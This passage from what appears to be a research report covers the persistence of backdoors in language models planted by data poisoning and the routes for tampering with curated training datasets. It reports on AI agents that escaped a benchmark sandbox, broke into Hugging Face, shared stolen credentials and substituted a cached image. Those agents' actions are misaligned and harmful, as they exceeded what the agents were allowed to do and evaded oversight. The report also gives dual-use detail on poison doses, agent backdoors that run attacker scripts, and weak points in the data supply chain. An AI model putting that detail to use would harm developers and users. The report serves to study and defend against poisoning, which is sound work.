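Souly and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor is harder to plant late in training. They took Pythia checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of a 143,000-step run and trained each on ten batches of entirely poisoned text. All three had a high attack success rate after four batches, so the backdoor was as easy to plant near the end of training as a quarter of the way through.

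For this comparison the team held the learning rate constant at its value near the end of the original schedule, the lowest of the run. This isolates the effect of the earlier clean text and is realistic for the last checkpoint, but it removes the usual difference between early and late phases, which is the learning rate. The team then repeated the test with each checkpoint's original rate. The models needed roughly the same number of poisoned batches, though results were noisier at the earliest checkpoint, where the rate was highest.

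Neither version establishes what 250 documents would do in a late phase. Four batches held about 4,000 poisoned samples and no clean text, a dose large enough to hide a moderate difference between positions. The team also measured success right after the poisoned batches. The comparison therefore shows how quickly a model learns a backdoor at each point, but not how much of the backdoor remains when training ends, which is where late data should have an advantage.

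The team also tested how the learning rate affects poisoning during fine-tuning. They trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. At a constant learning rate, putting all the poison at the end worked well if there were at least 100 poisoned examples. When the learning rate fell linearly, poison at the end mostly failed, which the team attributes to the small final steps. In a separate test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, cutting the learning-rate setting by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

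The effect of ordinary curated text depends on the learning rate in much the same way. So the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs is nearly constant across model sizes and amounts of clean text, but it changes with the learning rate. In the final stretch, an attacker probably needs more of them if the developer anneals the rate to zero, and fewer if it stays high.

This account does not fit the finding that, at a constant learning rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. The clean fine-tuning before the late examples made the behaviour harder to learn, and Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for why.

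### Count and share in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is cheap enough that researchers can vary the clean and poisoned data separately over a wide range. Souly and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found little change in how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They summarised the results with a fitted curve,

*attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)*

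where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. Because β sits in an exponent of an exponent, a few more poisoned examples make up for a great deal of clean data. On this curve, a hundredfold larger dataset raises the number needed for 80% success only from about 30 to 34. The team warns that other formulas would fit nearly as well, so the curve is a description of these runs and should not be stretched much beyond them.

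A more elaborate behaviour can require many more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model that uses software tools. Their backdoor added a hidden command that sent the user's credentials to an attacker. Across 161 runs, no model learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half of the data. With about 1,000 or more, models commonly learned it.

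The share of poisoned examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, the backdoor activated on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger in 31 of the 36 successfully poisoned models. When poisoned examples were in the majority, this was true of only 7 of 27. With 250 poisoned documents among 10 million, there is plenty of clean data to keep the backdoor hidden.

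However, some fine-tuning evidence suggests that an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 planted a covert preference as effectively as 4,000 among 10,000. The share may have mattered because the attack changes the model's general attitude and, in its basic form, has no trigger.

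### A theory in which the share matters

A theoretical paper from September 2026 approaches poisoning from the side of share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, did not study backdoors. They asked how much a model's performance on clean text suffers as the poison rate ε rises, where ε is the fraction of the pretraining tokens that someone has corrupted. They defined the damage as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text,

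*Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a matched clean model) − 1*

and found in their own pretraining runs that it roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C × εᵃ, with an exponent a that was not a whole number and drifted with model size and training time.

A fractional exponent is surprising. If the clean model is at a minimum of a smooth loss function and poison shifts its weights by an amount proportional to ε, the damage should grow as ε², because loss near the minimum rises with the square of the distance from it. Halder and colleagues prove that damage grows as ε² in any smooth problem of this kind, so a fractional exponent requires something that breaks the smoothness.

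The effect of poisoning can be solved exactly in a simple regression problem with P unknown weights and D training examples. Each example carries information about only one weight. The clean examples are heavy-tailed, so a few are far larger than the rest. The chance that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q), and a smaller q means more extreme examples. The learner caps the size of every example at τ. A high cap preserves the rare, informative examples but also gives poisoned ones more influence on the fit, so the best cap lies in between and depends on ε.

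The result depends on how much clean data there is for each weight.

If data is scarce, so that P/D stays fixed, each weight has only a few clean examples. Most weights receive no poison, but a single poisoned example can outvote the clean ones on the weight it hits. The error there is of order τ², and a fraction of weights proportional to ε suffers it. The total damage is

*Δ ≈ K × τ^(−q) + C × ε × τ²*

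where K and C are constants. With the best cap, the damage grows as ε^(q/(q+2)).

If data is ample, each weight has many clean examples and its share of the poisoned ones. The poison now shifts every weight slightly, by about ετ, and the damage goes with the square of the total shift:

*Δ ≈ constant × (A × τ^(−(q−1)) + B × ε × τ)²*

where A and B are constants. With the best cap this grows as ε^(2−2/q).

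For q = 2, the exponent is 1 when data is ample and 1/2 when it is scarce, so cutting the poison rate a hundredfold would reduce the damage a hundredfold in the first case but only tenfold in the second. For q above about 1.24, small amounts of poison are disproportionately harmful when data is scarce.

The theory is compatible with the finding that 250 documents suffice, because the two measure different things. Producing gibberish after a rare trigger barely affects a model's average perplexity on clean text, so a model could have a perfect backdoor and a Δ of almost zero. Halder and colleagues also used higher poison rates than those in attack studies, and they present the link between their regression problem and real language models as a set of hypotheses.

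Still, the two regimes suggest why some attacks might depend on the number of poisoned examples and others on their share of the training data. A trigger that never occurs in clean text resembles a weight with no clean examples, which a little poison can set no matter how much clean text is added elsewhere. The model's view of a much-discussed subject resembles a weight with thousands of clean examples, which counteract the poison. This analogy fits the difference between the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted and the preference that Draganov and colleagues planted, but nobody has tested it directly.

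### What each rule means for a small dataset

The running example has a training run of 1 trillion tokens, a late phase of 100 billion, and a curated dataset of 10 billion tokens that the model trains on twice. The table compares how many poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens an attacker would need if the poison were spread over the whole run, where the model trains on each document once, or placed in the curated dataset. For the share rule, we assume that what matters is the poison's share of the phase in which it appears.

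| Rule | Spread over the whole run | Placed in the curated dataset |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed count of 250 documents | 250 | 250 |
| A fixed share of 0.001% | 10,000 | 500 |
| A fixed share of 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |

If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, targeting the small dataset does not by itself reduce that number. Repetition would halve it to 125 if reading one document twice teaches a model as much as reading two different ones, but Souly and colleagues did not test repeated documents. If the attack instead needs a fixed share of the training data, targeting the small dataset cuts the number of documents needed by a factor of twenty, because the phase is a tenth of the run and each document is read twice.

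The rules also differ on whether this attack would work. Its 250 documents exactly meet the fixed count, but they make up 0.0005% of the late phase, which is below both thresholds in the table (half of the lower one and 1/200 of the higher one).

Even if the number of poisoned documents needed is the same for any dataset size, an attacker has reason to prefer the curated dataset if it is easier to get into or if the learning rate makes poison more effective at that stage. But the poison is also easier to find there. The attacker's 250 documents are one in 40,000 of the curated dataset's documents but would be one in 4 million of the whole run's, so a document that an inspector samples at random is a hundred times as likely to be poisoned.

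### Persistence through fine-tuning and preference training

Souly and colleagues did not post-train their 72 models. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) had already tested that step in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned and placed at random positions. Using only clean data, they then turned the models into chatbots through supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one.

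The researchers tried four attacks. The first produced gibberish after a trigger, and the second made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose private instructions. The third was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model's comparisons between products or facts.

Three of the four attacks had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack was the strongest, making some models respond to the trigger with gibberish on up to 100% of prompts. The prompt-repeating attack worked better than a hand-written extraction prompt on all but the smallest model. The biased comparisons also persisted. However, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) later found that fine-tuning removed more of a planted preference in larger models.

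The attack on safety training failed because the models never learned to answer harmful requests coherently with this amount of poison, not because post-training removed the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such behaviour needs more examples than the other attack behaviours, or more capable models.

They also tested the gibberish attack at lower poisoning rates. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect persisted through post-training even at 0.001%, which is 1 million tokens out of 100 billion. That is a little over twice as many poisoned tokens as Souly and colleagues used.

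Souly and colleagues got a less worrying result with a different kind of post-training. They further trained models that switched from English to German after a trigger, using German questions with English answers. For Pythia, 2,000 such examples reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had acquired the backdoor in fine-tuning, 100 examples brought it below 30%.

The two results are compatible because the later training differed. Ordinary chatbot training contains nothing about answering in gibberish, so it does little to remove that behaviour. Training on the German questions directly countered the planted behaviour, even though the questions never contained the trigger. Developers can train directly against a behaviour only if they already think of it as undesirable. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is an obvious case, but few developers would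 think to train against a hidden preference for one obscure command.

### Backdoors in agents

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a pretraining backdoor against the longest sequence of clean later training so far. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, again with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned and at random positions. They then used supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer terminal. The planted behaviour was an action instead of text, and the attack succeeded if the agent issued a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address.

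Hu and colleagues compared two poison designs. Demonstrations are invented conversations in which an assistant encounters the trigger and issues the command. Declarations are ordinary-looking documents that mention the link between trigger and command as if it were a fact. They tested each design with two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant where the agent reads it. The other was an ordinary string, a company's name in a file path, which may appear without the attacker's help.

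The paper's main result is an attack success rate of about 92% for the 4-billion-parameter model. A prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contains the malicious command. The last column of the table shows the single-attempt rate, which is closer to what other studies report.

| Model | Design and trigger | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Same, single attempt |
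|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Declaration, ordinary | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 1.7B | Declaration, ordinary | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4B | Declaration, rare | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| 1.7B | Declaration, rare | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | Demonstration, ordinary | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | Demonstration, ordinary | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
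| 4B | Demonstration, rare | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.7B | Demonstration, rare | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These are averages over three training runs, which varied widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with declarations and the ordinary trigger, the final rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Surprisingly, the attack's success rate rose sharply after fine-tuning on clean data. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had picked up the backdoor but could not express it until fine-tuning taught it the format of the agent's conversations. A developer who tested the model straight after pretraining could therefore have seen almost no sign of the backdoor. Preference training then changed little, and reinforcement learning modestly lowered some of the success rates.

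Poisoned declarations survive later training much better than poisoned demonstrations. Hu and colleagues think that demonstrations teach a habit of responding, which clean conversations overwrite, while declarations teach something more like a belief, which clean conversations do not correct. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not examine the models' internals to test it.

The gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from the different tasks used to test them. The team tested the ordinary trigger with requests to set up software, where downloading a script is natural. They tested the rare trigger with unrelated tasks such as checking files, and deliberately removed requests to download or install anything. The trigger-free controls were also terminal tasks of the second kind, and poisoned models almost never issued the command on them. These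 controls do not show how often a poisoned model would issue the command in response to a setup request that did not contain the company's name.

The poisoning did not measurably harm general ability. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After reinforcement learning, the models poisoned with declarations chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean one. A developer who compared only these scores would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

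### How far the figure of 250 carries over

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the agent study used about 500,000 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues also tried far fewer, with a single training run for each setting. With 250 documents, no model of any size issued the malicious command in any of the five settings. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model issued it at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of individual attempts.

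A set of 250 poisoned documents was enough to teach a model to produce gibberish, but not to plant a command that survives agent training. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the harder behaviour and how much from the post-training. The poisoned documents in the agent study were also shorter, at about 200 tokens each, compared with nearly 1,700 in the study by Souly and colleagues.

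Nor did the low-dose runs follow either rule neatly. Three of them used the same 50,000 declarations with the rare trigger:

| Model | Training text | Poison rate, whole run | Success after reinforcement learning, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4B | 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The three results should be similar if only the number of poisoned examples mattered, and the first should be the highest if their share of the data mattered. The middle result might be the highest because larger models learn the association better while more clean text weakens it. It could also be chance, since each result comes from a single run and the repeated runs at 0.1% varied so much.

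### Why clean training removes some effects and spares others

Clean training can weaken a planted behaviour in three ways. The most direct is contradiction, where the new text contains a different response to the same situation, so gradient updates make the old response less likely. The second is interference, where training on unrelated text changes weights that the behaviour also depends on. The third is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step.

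Training on clean text mostly doesn't counteract a backdoor with a rare trigger, because text without the trigger produces no gradient against the planted response. The backdoor can still fade through interference and weight decay, but both are slow. They may be even slower in post-training. For example, Hu and colleagues set weight decay to zero for both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and their peak learning rate in fine-tuning was 25 times lower than in pretraining.

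A slant lacks this protection, as does any behaviour that ordinary post-training covers, such as answering in the user's language or refusing harmful requests.

Souly and colleagues measured how slow the wear can be. They planted the language-switching backdoor in the last Pythia checkpoint with five poisoned batches and continued with clean text for the roughly 1,000 steps that remained. The attack success rate fell approximately with the logarithm of the number of clean steps,

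*success after t clean steps ≈ starting level − k × log t*

where k is a constant. Under this pattern, each tenfold increase in clean training removes about the same amount. If going from 10 clean steps to 100 costs the attacker 10 percentage points, the next 10 points would take another 900 steps and the 10 after that another 9,000. A short clean phase at the end of training would therefore take off some of the effect, but removing the rest that way would be expensive.

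Clean training also helped the attacker by making the backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoned batches, the model sometimes switched language in response to strings that merely resembled the trigger, which might have exposed the backdoor. These false activations disappeared quickly during the clean steps, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. Souly and colleagues point out that this is a reason to poison early. If an attacker poisons the late phase, less clean text follows to remove the false activations.

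A rare trigger does not completely protect a backdoor from later training. In the Llama 3.1 experiments, a long stretch of clean fine-tuning after the poisoning brought the attack success rate close to zero, even though the clean data never contained the trigger. Backdoors that a model has learned equally well can differ in how long they last. When Souly and colleagues planted the same backdoor in Pythia with three different mixtures of clean and poisoned batches, the attack success rate began near 100% in all three cases and then declined at different speeds. They found no rule that explained the differences.

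Whether a backdoor survives later training may also depend on which model wrote the poisoned examples. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes five agent backdoors that still had success rates of 54% to 77% after a later round of fine-tuning. When the researchers planted them again using examples from a different model, the agents again learned them perfectly, but the same later fine-tuning erased four of the five. The researchers had picked the five backdoors that lasted best the first time, so some decline was to be expected, and they call the result a tendency. Still, it suggests that a high success rate right after poisoning is a poor predictor of what will remain after post-training.

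### Which studies poisoned only the late phase

Most of this evidence comes from poison spread over the whole of pretraining.

| Study | Where the poison went | Later clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 72 models | Whole pretraining run | None after pretraining |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | Short continuations from saved checkpoints | More pretraining, or examples opposing the behaviour |
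| Zhang and colleagues | Whole pretraining run | Supervised fine-tuning, preference training |
| Hu and colleagues | Whole pretraining run | The same, then reinforcement learning |
| Graf and colleagues | Whole pretraining run | Supervised fine-tuning |

The Pythia test at step 142,000 is the only one in the table that put poison exclusively at the end of pretraining, and it used whole batches of poison. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) took a related approach, planting backdoors by continuing the pretraining of finished models and measuring natural forgetting with a separate run on clean text. Each backdoor's examples made up 1% of every batch, which is 2,000 times the poison rate in the late phase of the running example.

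Tice and colleagues confined their documents about AI behaviour to mid-training and then post-trained the models, but they used hundreds of millions of tokens and no trigger. None of these experiments combined a few hundred poisoned documents in a curated mix with the lowering of the learning rate that a developer would use, followed by full post-training. Hu and colleagues list mid-training as an open question for their attack.

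Developers could help answer this question by planting harmless backdoors in their own models, as Zhang and colleagues propose, and tracking them through every stage of training. *Gaperon* (2025) describes the first step, planting the backdoors, in an open family of English-French models. The pretraining data included 25,600 poisoned samples for each of two triggers, about a hundred times the number in the running example. Each trigger switches the model from English to another language. To find the dose below which a late-phase backdoor fails, developers would need to test several much smaller doses, placed only in the curated data.

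## Who can alter a curated dataset before it is used

An attacker who knows how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs still has to get them into the dataset. The attacker can either obtain write access, which is permission to add or change files, or produce text that someone with write access will add willingly. The second premise holds for a dataset if people outside the developer can do either.

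### From author to training run

Suppose the 10 million documents in the running example are worked problems and explanations from a vendor. They pass through seven steps between the author and the training run.

| Step | Who can change the text | What a malicious change could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Contractors, and any model they use for drafting | A correct solution that also contains a planted claim |
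| Collection | Staff who choose the sources; owners of those sources | Extra documents, or an extra source on the list |
| Vendor platform | The vendor's reviewers, engineers and administrators | Edits to items that reviewers have already approved |
| Delivery | Holders of the vendor's accounts; the hosting platform | A different file under the same name |
| Storage | The developer's data engineers, cloud administrators and automated jobs | A few altered rows among millions |
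| Filtering | The team that maintains the filters; suppliers of the quality classifier | An exemption for one source |
| Mixing | Engineers who set the proportions | No altered text, only a higher number of repetitions |

The vendor controls most of the first four steps, and the developer controls the last three. Anyone who steals an account at either company can do whatever the account's owner can.

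A check can catch only changes made before it runs. A contractor who plants something while writing still has to get it past the vendor's reviewers and the developer's filters, whereas someone who edits the stored files after filtering may face no further inspection. But the contractor doesn't have to break into any system, and the planted text arrives with valid records. Signing each file on delivery would expose the later edit, but not text the contractor planted before delivery.

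An engineer who sets the mixture can strengthen existing poison without editing any text. If the dataset in the running example appeared four times instead of twice, the model would train on poisoned documents 1,000 times instead of 500. The dataset would also make up 40% of the phase, and a colleague who read the recipe might well question that share.

When a dataset is reused, more people have had the chance to alter it. Instella-MoE was mid-trained on Olmo 3's released mix, so its developers depended on everyone who had handled that data for the Olmo team and on the platform that hosted it.

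### The breach at Mercor

The best-documented break-in at a data vendor happened in spring 2026 at Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data. Its clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The breach shows how exposed a vendor can be, but Mercor mostly sells data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and no late-stage pretraining dataset is known to have been involved.

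The attack that reached Mercor began with Trivy, a widely used security scanner. A group called TeamPCP attacked Trivy and through it obtained the credentials of a LiteLLM maintainer. LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. On 27 March, the group used those credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository from which Python programmers install packages. The malicious code collected passwords, access keys and cloud credentials from any computer that ran it.

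The malicious versions were available for roughly 40 minutes, according to The Next Web. In Fortune, Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, says only that they were removed within hours. The package has 97 million downloads a month, an average of about 90,000 every 40 minutes. Many of the downloads in that window would have been of older, clean versions, but automated systems often install the newest release without anyone deciding that they should.

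By 2 April, Mercor had confirmed to Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The extortion gang Lapsus$ said it had taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples. The security company Trend Micro concluded that the wider campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure, so the malicious code probably reached Mercor by chance and the extortionists became interested afterwards.

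The Next Web lists the claimed contents of the four terabytes as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. These account for the whole total, and none of them is a training dataset. Nolan mentions unconfirmed online reports that the breach also exposed some customers' datasets. Some of that material could have been in the source code or the database.

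Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects with Mercor running. A later AI-written summary in the OECD's incident database, *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, puts the reach of the LiteLLM attack at over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. These figures probably measure exposure to the malicious package, which is much broader than data loss.

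Attackers compromised the same library again in October. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan et al., 2026) describes another malicious version that stole credentials, so a vendor that had replaced every password after March would have had to replace them again.

### Stolen data and altered data

Public accounts of the Mercor breach describe theft, and none reports that anyone changed training data. This is only moderately reassuring, because neither Mercor nor its customers have published a check of the data against earlier copies. The attackers' behaviour is somewhat better evidence that the data was not changed. Lapsus$ advertised the breach and put the stolen data up for auction, which prompted several of the most capable AI companies to investigate. Someone who had poisoned the data would have wanted to avoid that attention.

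Read access can still help someone alter a dataset later. The Next Web reports that the breach may have exposed data selection criteria, labelling protocols and training strategies. The selection criteria would be useful to an attacker because they describe the text that a developer will accept. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that poisoning by insiders may succeed more often partly because insiders can study the filters and write text that passes them. Stolen documentation gives an outsider some of the same advantage.

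The stolen source code for the vendor's platform would also show an attacker how items move from draft to approval and at which points nobody checks them. The stolen user records may cover more than 40,000 contractors and customers, including names and Social Security numbers, which an attacker could use to impersonate or pressure a contractor.

Theft leads most directly to alteration when the thief takes credentials. The malicious LiteLLM code collected cloud keys, and if a key lets a program save files to a storage account, a thief who has the key can save files there too. A developer assessing a breach at a supplier therefore needs to know which files were taken, what each stolen credential permitted, and how long it continued to work.

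### Open datasets and the platforms that host them

An open dataset's maintainers can change it, and so can anyone with a maintainer's credentials. Contributors can add to it if the maintainers accept their work. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes a practical way to poison an agent, in which an attacker contributes bad examples to an open dataset that developers already trust. *Trained to betray*, published in November 2026 by Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands. Both works concern fine-tuning or other post-training, but developers often take late-stage pretraining data from the same public platforms.

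In the first-person account *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset*, the author claims to have uploaded a backdoored dataset to Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models and datasets, where it stayed for six months and was downloaded 2,400 times. Hugging Face reportedly removed it within 48 hours of being alerted in April 2026 but could not notify the people who had downloaded it, so they would have learned of the problem only by chance. Nobody has independently confirmed the story, and the author does not know whether anyone trained a model on the data.

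In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face itself. OpenAI was testing the agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and had meant to keep them off the internet, but they escaped and targeted Hugging Face because it might hold material related to the test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they got in by using a malicious dataset. Flaws in the platform's automatic processing of uploaded datasets let this one run code on Hugging Face's machines.

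An attacker can use a malicious dataset to compromise the computers that process it, as well as the model that trains on it. Experiments on poisoned text do not cover the first risk. If a developer's processing system were vulnerable to such an attack, one malicious file from a minor supplier could give the attacker write access to all the other datasets in the same storage.

The agents also had a simpler way to change datasets. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public Hugging Face dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and then shared the credentials with other agents. Anyone else who found them could have edited whatever those users were allowed to edit, without breaking into Hugging Face. The report does not identify the users or their datasets.

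The agents then ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. They used public dataset repositories to pass commands and store stolen files. They also changed a private source-code repository and proposed the change for inclusion, but nobody merged it.

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. It later reported in a forensic timeline, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the benchmark. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, distinguishes between access, modification and publication. The agents had permission to write in some places, even though Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that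 had shipped.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published in August by the evaluation group METR, examines why about 700 agents joined the attack and how they coordinated it. METR did not set out to check the datasets. The report finds that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, which makes it unlikely that they altered training data for its own sake. The evidence that they left the public datasets alone comes largely from Hugging Face's own records.

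The closest this incident came to a substituted dataset was inside OpenAI, where the company's agents tampered with a cache, a collection of local copies that saves computers from downloading the same file repeatedly. They got it to store their own container image, a packaged piece of software, under the name of a trusted one. Any program that requested the trusted image would have received theirs, but OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. A developer that keeps datasets in a shared cache and identifies them only by name would face the same danger.

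### Licensed and bought archives

A long-established archive is hard for an outsider to poison. Most of its text was written before the developer took an interest in it, so its authors could not have been writing with a model in mind. An outsider might get new text into a collection such as Soofi S's German press archives through press releases, sponsored articles or readers' letters, but cannot change old articles without access to a publisher's system.

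Publishers and archive operators have that access, usually because they need to correct errors, remove articles after legal complaints and convert old files into new formats. A developer who receives the archive once has no earlier copy to compare it with. If someone altered 250 of the German collection's 193 million articles, or one in 772,000, a developer would be unlikely to find the changes by reading samples.

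Some newer suppliers of training data have much less experience of publishing. Forbes reported in 2026 that closing startups were selling their internal messages, emails and code to AI companies. In the part of the report reproduced in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*, the head of SimpleClosure, a firm that winds down startups, describes a "gold rush". Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* gives the price as up to $100,000 in one place and hundreds of thousands of dollars in another. Developers want these records because they show how people communicate and make decisions at work, which is useful for training agents, according to TechSpot. The reports do not say whether any of this text is used in mid-training.

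Several parties can alter these records. Employees wrote the messages, presumably without expecting them to be used to train a model. Founders or liquidators then choose what to sell, when the company has few staff left to notice a change. The broker, SimpleClosure, removes all personal information before the sale, which requires editing the archive, potentially on a very large scale.

Malicious edits are harder to recognise because the broker is required to remove personal information from the archive. Comparing the delivered archive with the original would reveal many differences, nearly all of them names, addresses and other details that the broker was supposed to remove. The buyer usually could not make this comparison anyway, because the information is removed so that the buyer never sees it. There is no public evidence that any broker or seller has inserted text into such an archive,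 but it would be easier than inserting text into a newspaper's archive, because former readers and rival publishers may hold copies of the newspaper.

### The open-web route

Researchers first worried about people who had no relationship with the developer. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues described two ways such people could control part of a dataset. The first applied to image collections distributed as lists of web addresses. Some of the listed domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and serve new content to everyone who downloaded the collection later. They calculated that about $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large datasets.

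Sites such as Wikipedia release complete copies of their text on a predictable schedule. A malicious edit made shortly before a copy is taken would remain in that copy even if volunteer editors removed it from the live site minutes later. A model could therefore be trained on different text from what the person who approved the source saw.

Curation makes planting pages on the open web a less certain way to alter a dataset. If planted pages on the Olmo 3 team's hand-picked sites survived filtering at the same 2.83% rate as ordinary ones, an attacker would need about 8,800 of them to get 250 into the dataset. On the same assumption, the attacker would need 2,500 for the team's larger web component, where one page in ten survived.

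Those figures are too high for a careful attacker, because quality classifiers give high scores to clear, educational prose. An attacker can write such prose or have a model write it, so planted pages might survive much more often than average. The figures are too low for a careless attacker who copies the same page thousands of times, since duplicate removal would delete nearly all the copies. For the hand-picked component, the attacker would also have to publish on one of the chosen sites, which is easy on a public forum but difficult on a university's course pages.

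### The DeepSeek R1 claim

Banerjee and Aarne write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator "successfully backdoored" R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pliny had put text in public code repositories on GitHub, and DeepSeek supposedly trained R1 on it. Users could then get around the model's safety training. If this account is right, it would be the first known case of a stranger poisoning a major model through the open web.

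The evidence for this is weak. Banerjee and Aarne cite a single text, *Poison in the Pipeline*, which Pliny co-wrote. DeepSeek has not released R1's training data, so outsiders cannot check whether it contained the repositories. No one has trained a second R1 without them for comparison.

A model can respond to planted text for reasons other than having trained on it. If it can search the web, it may find the text while answering. The prompt may also be an effective jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, and would work on a model that had never seen the repositories. Both explanations are fairly easy to test because DeepSeek released R1's weights. Running R1 without internet access would rule out the first, and trying the same prompt on models whose training ended before Pliny posted the text would test the second. A strong effect in R1 and none in comparable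 earlier models would not prove the claim, but it would make it much more credible.

The claim is plausible in principle, since a few hundred documents can implant a simple backdoor and code repositories are a standard source of training text. Even if it is true, the text may not have reached a curated dataset. It would more likely be in bulk pretraining data.

### What curation and contracts keep out

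Most people who might want to poison a model cannot access a vendor's platform or a licensed archive. Banerjee and Aarne describe anonymous poisoning of pretraining data as "spray and pray", because the attacker does not know whether the text will survive filtering, enter the training run or have the intended effect. They think attacks on post-training data generally require inside access, with a few exceptions such as users' ratings of answers. The same reasoning applies to late-stage data that a developer buys or writes itself.

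Contracts also remove anonymity. Mercor had interviewed its contractors on video and kept copies of their identity documents, which is why the breach was so harmful to them. A contractor who planted text under those conditions would take a considerable personal risk. A vendor caught planting text could lose every major customer at once.

This is a good argument against the idea that any stranger can poison a late-stage dataset. It applies less well to web text, which is still a large part of late-stage mixes such as those of Olmo 3 and Soofi S. It also assumes that only the owner of an account uses it, but the LiteLLM attack gave criminals working credentials from a very large number of organisations in under an hour.

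Developers may also check data less carefully when they trust its source. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers inspect post-training data less rigorously than web data, because they expect attacks from the public internet and may underestimate insiders, but the two do not measure this. If developers treat expensive vendor data the same way, curation reduces the number of possible attackers but gives those who remain a better chance of success.

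### Which attackers could use these routes

Nobody has publicly documented a confirmed malicious change to a late-stage dataset, so a comparison of attackers has to rely on their access, their motives and the amount of text they could supply.

| Attacker | Likely access | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous outsider | Web pages, contributions to open datasets | Cannot tell whether the text gets in |
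| Contractor | Their own writing or reviewing tasks | The vendor knows who they are; small volume |
| Supplier | A whole dataset | Loss of customers |
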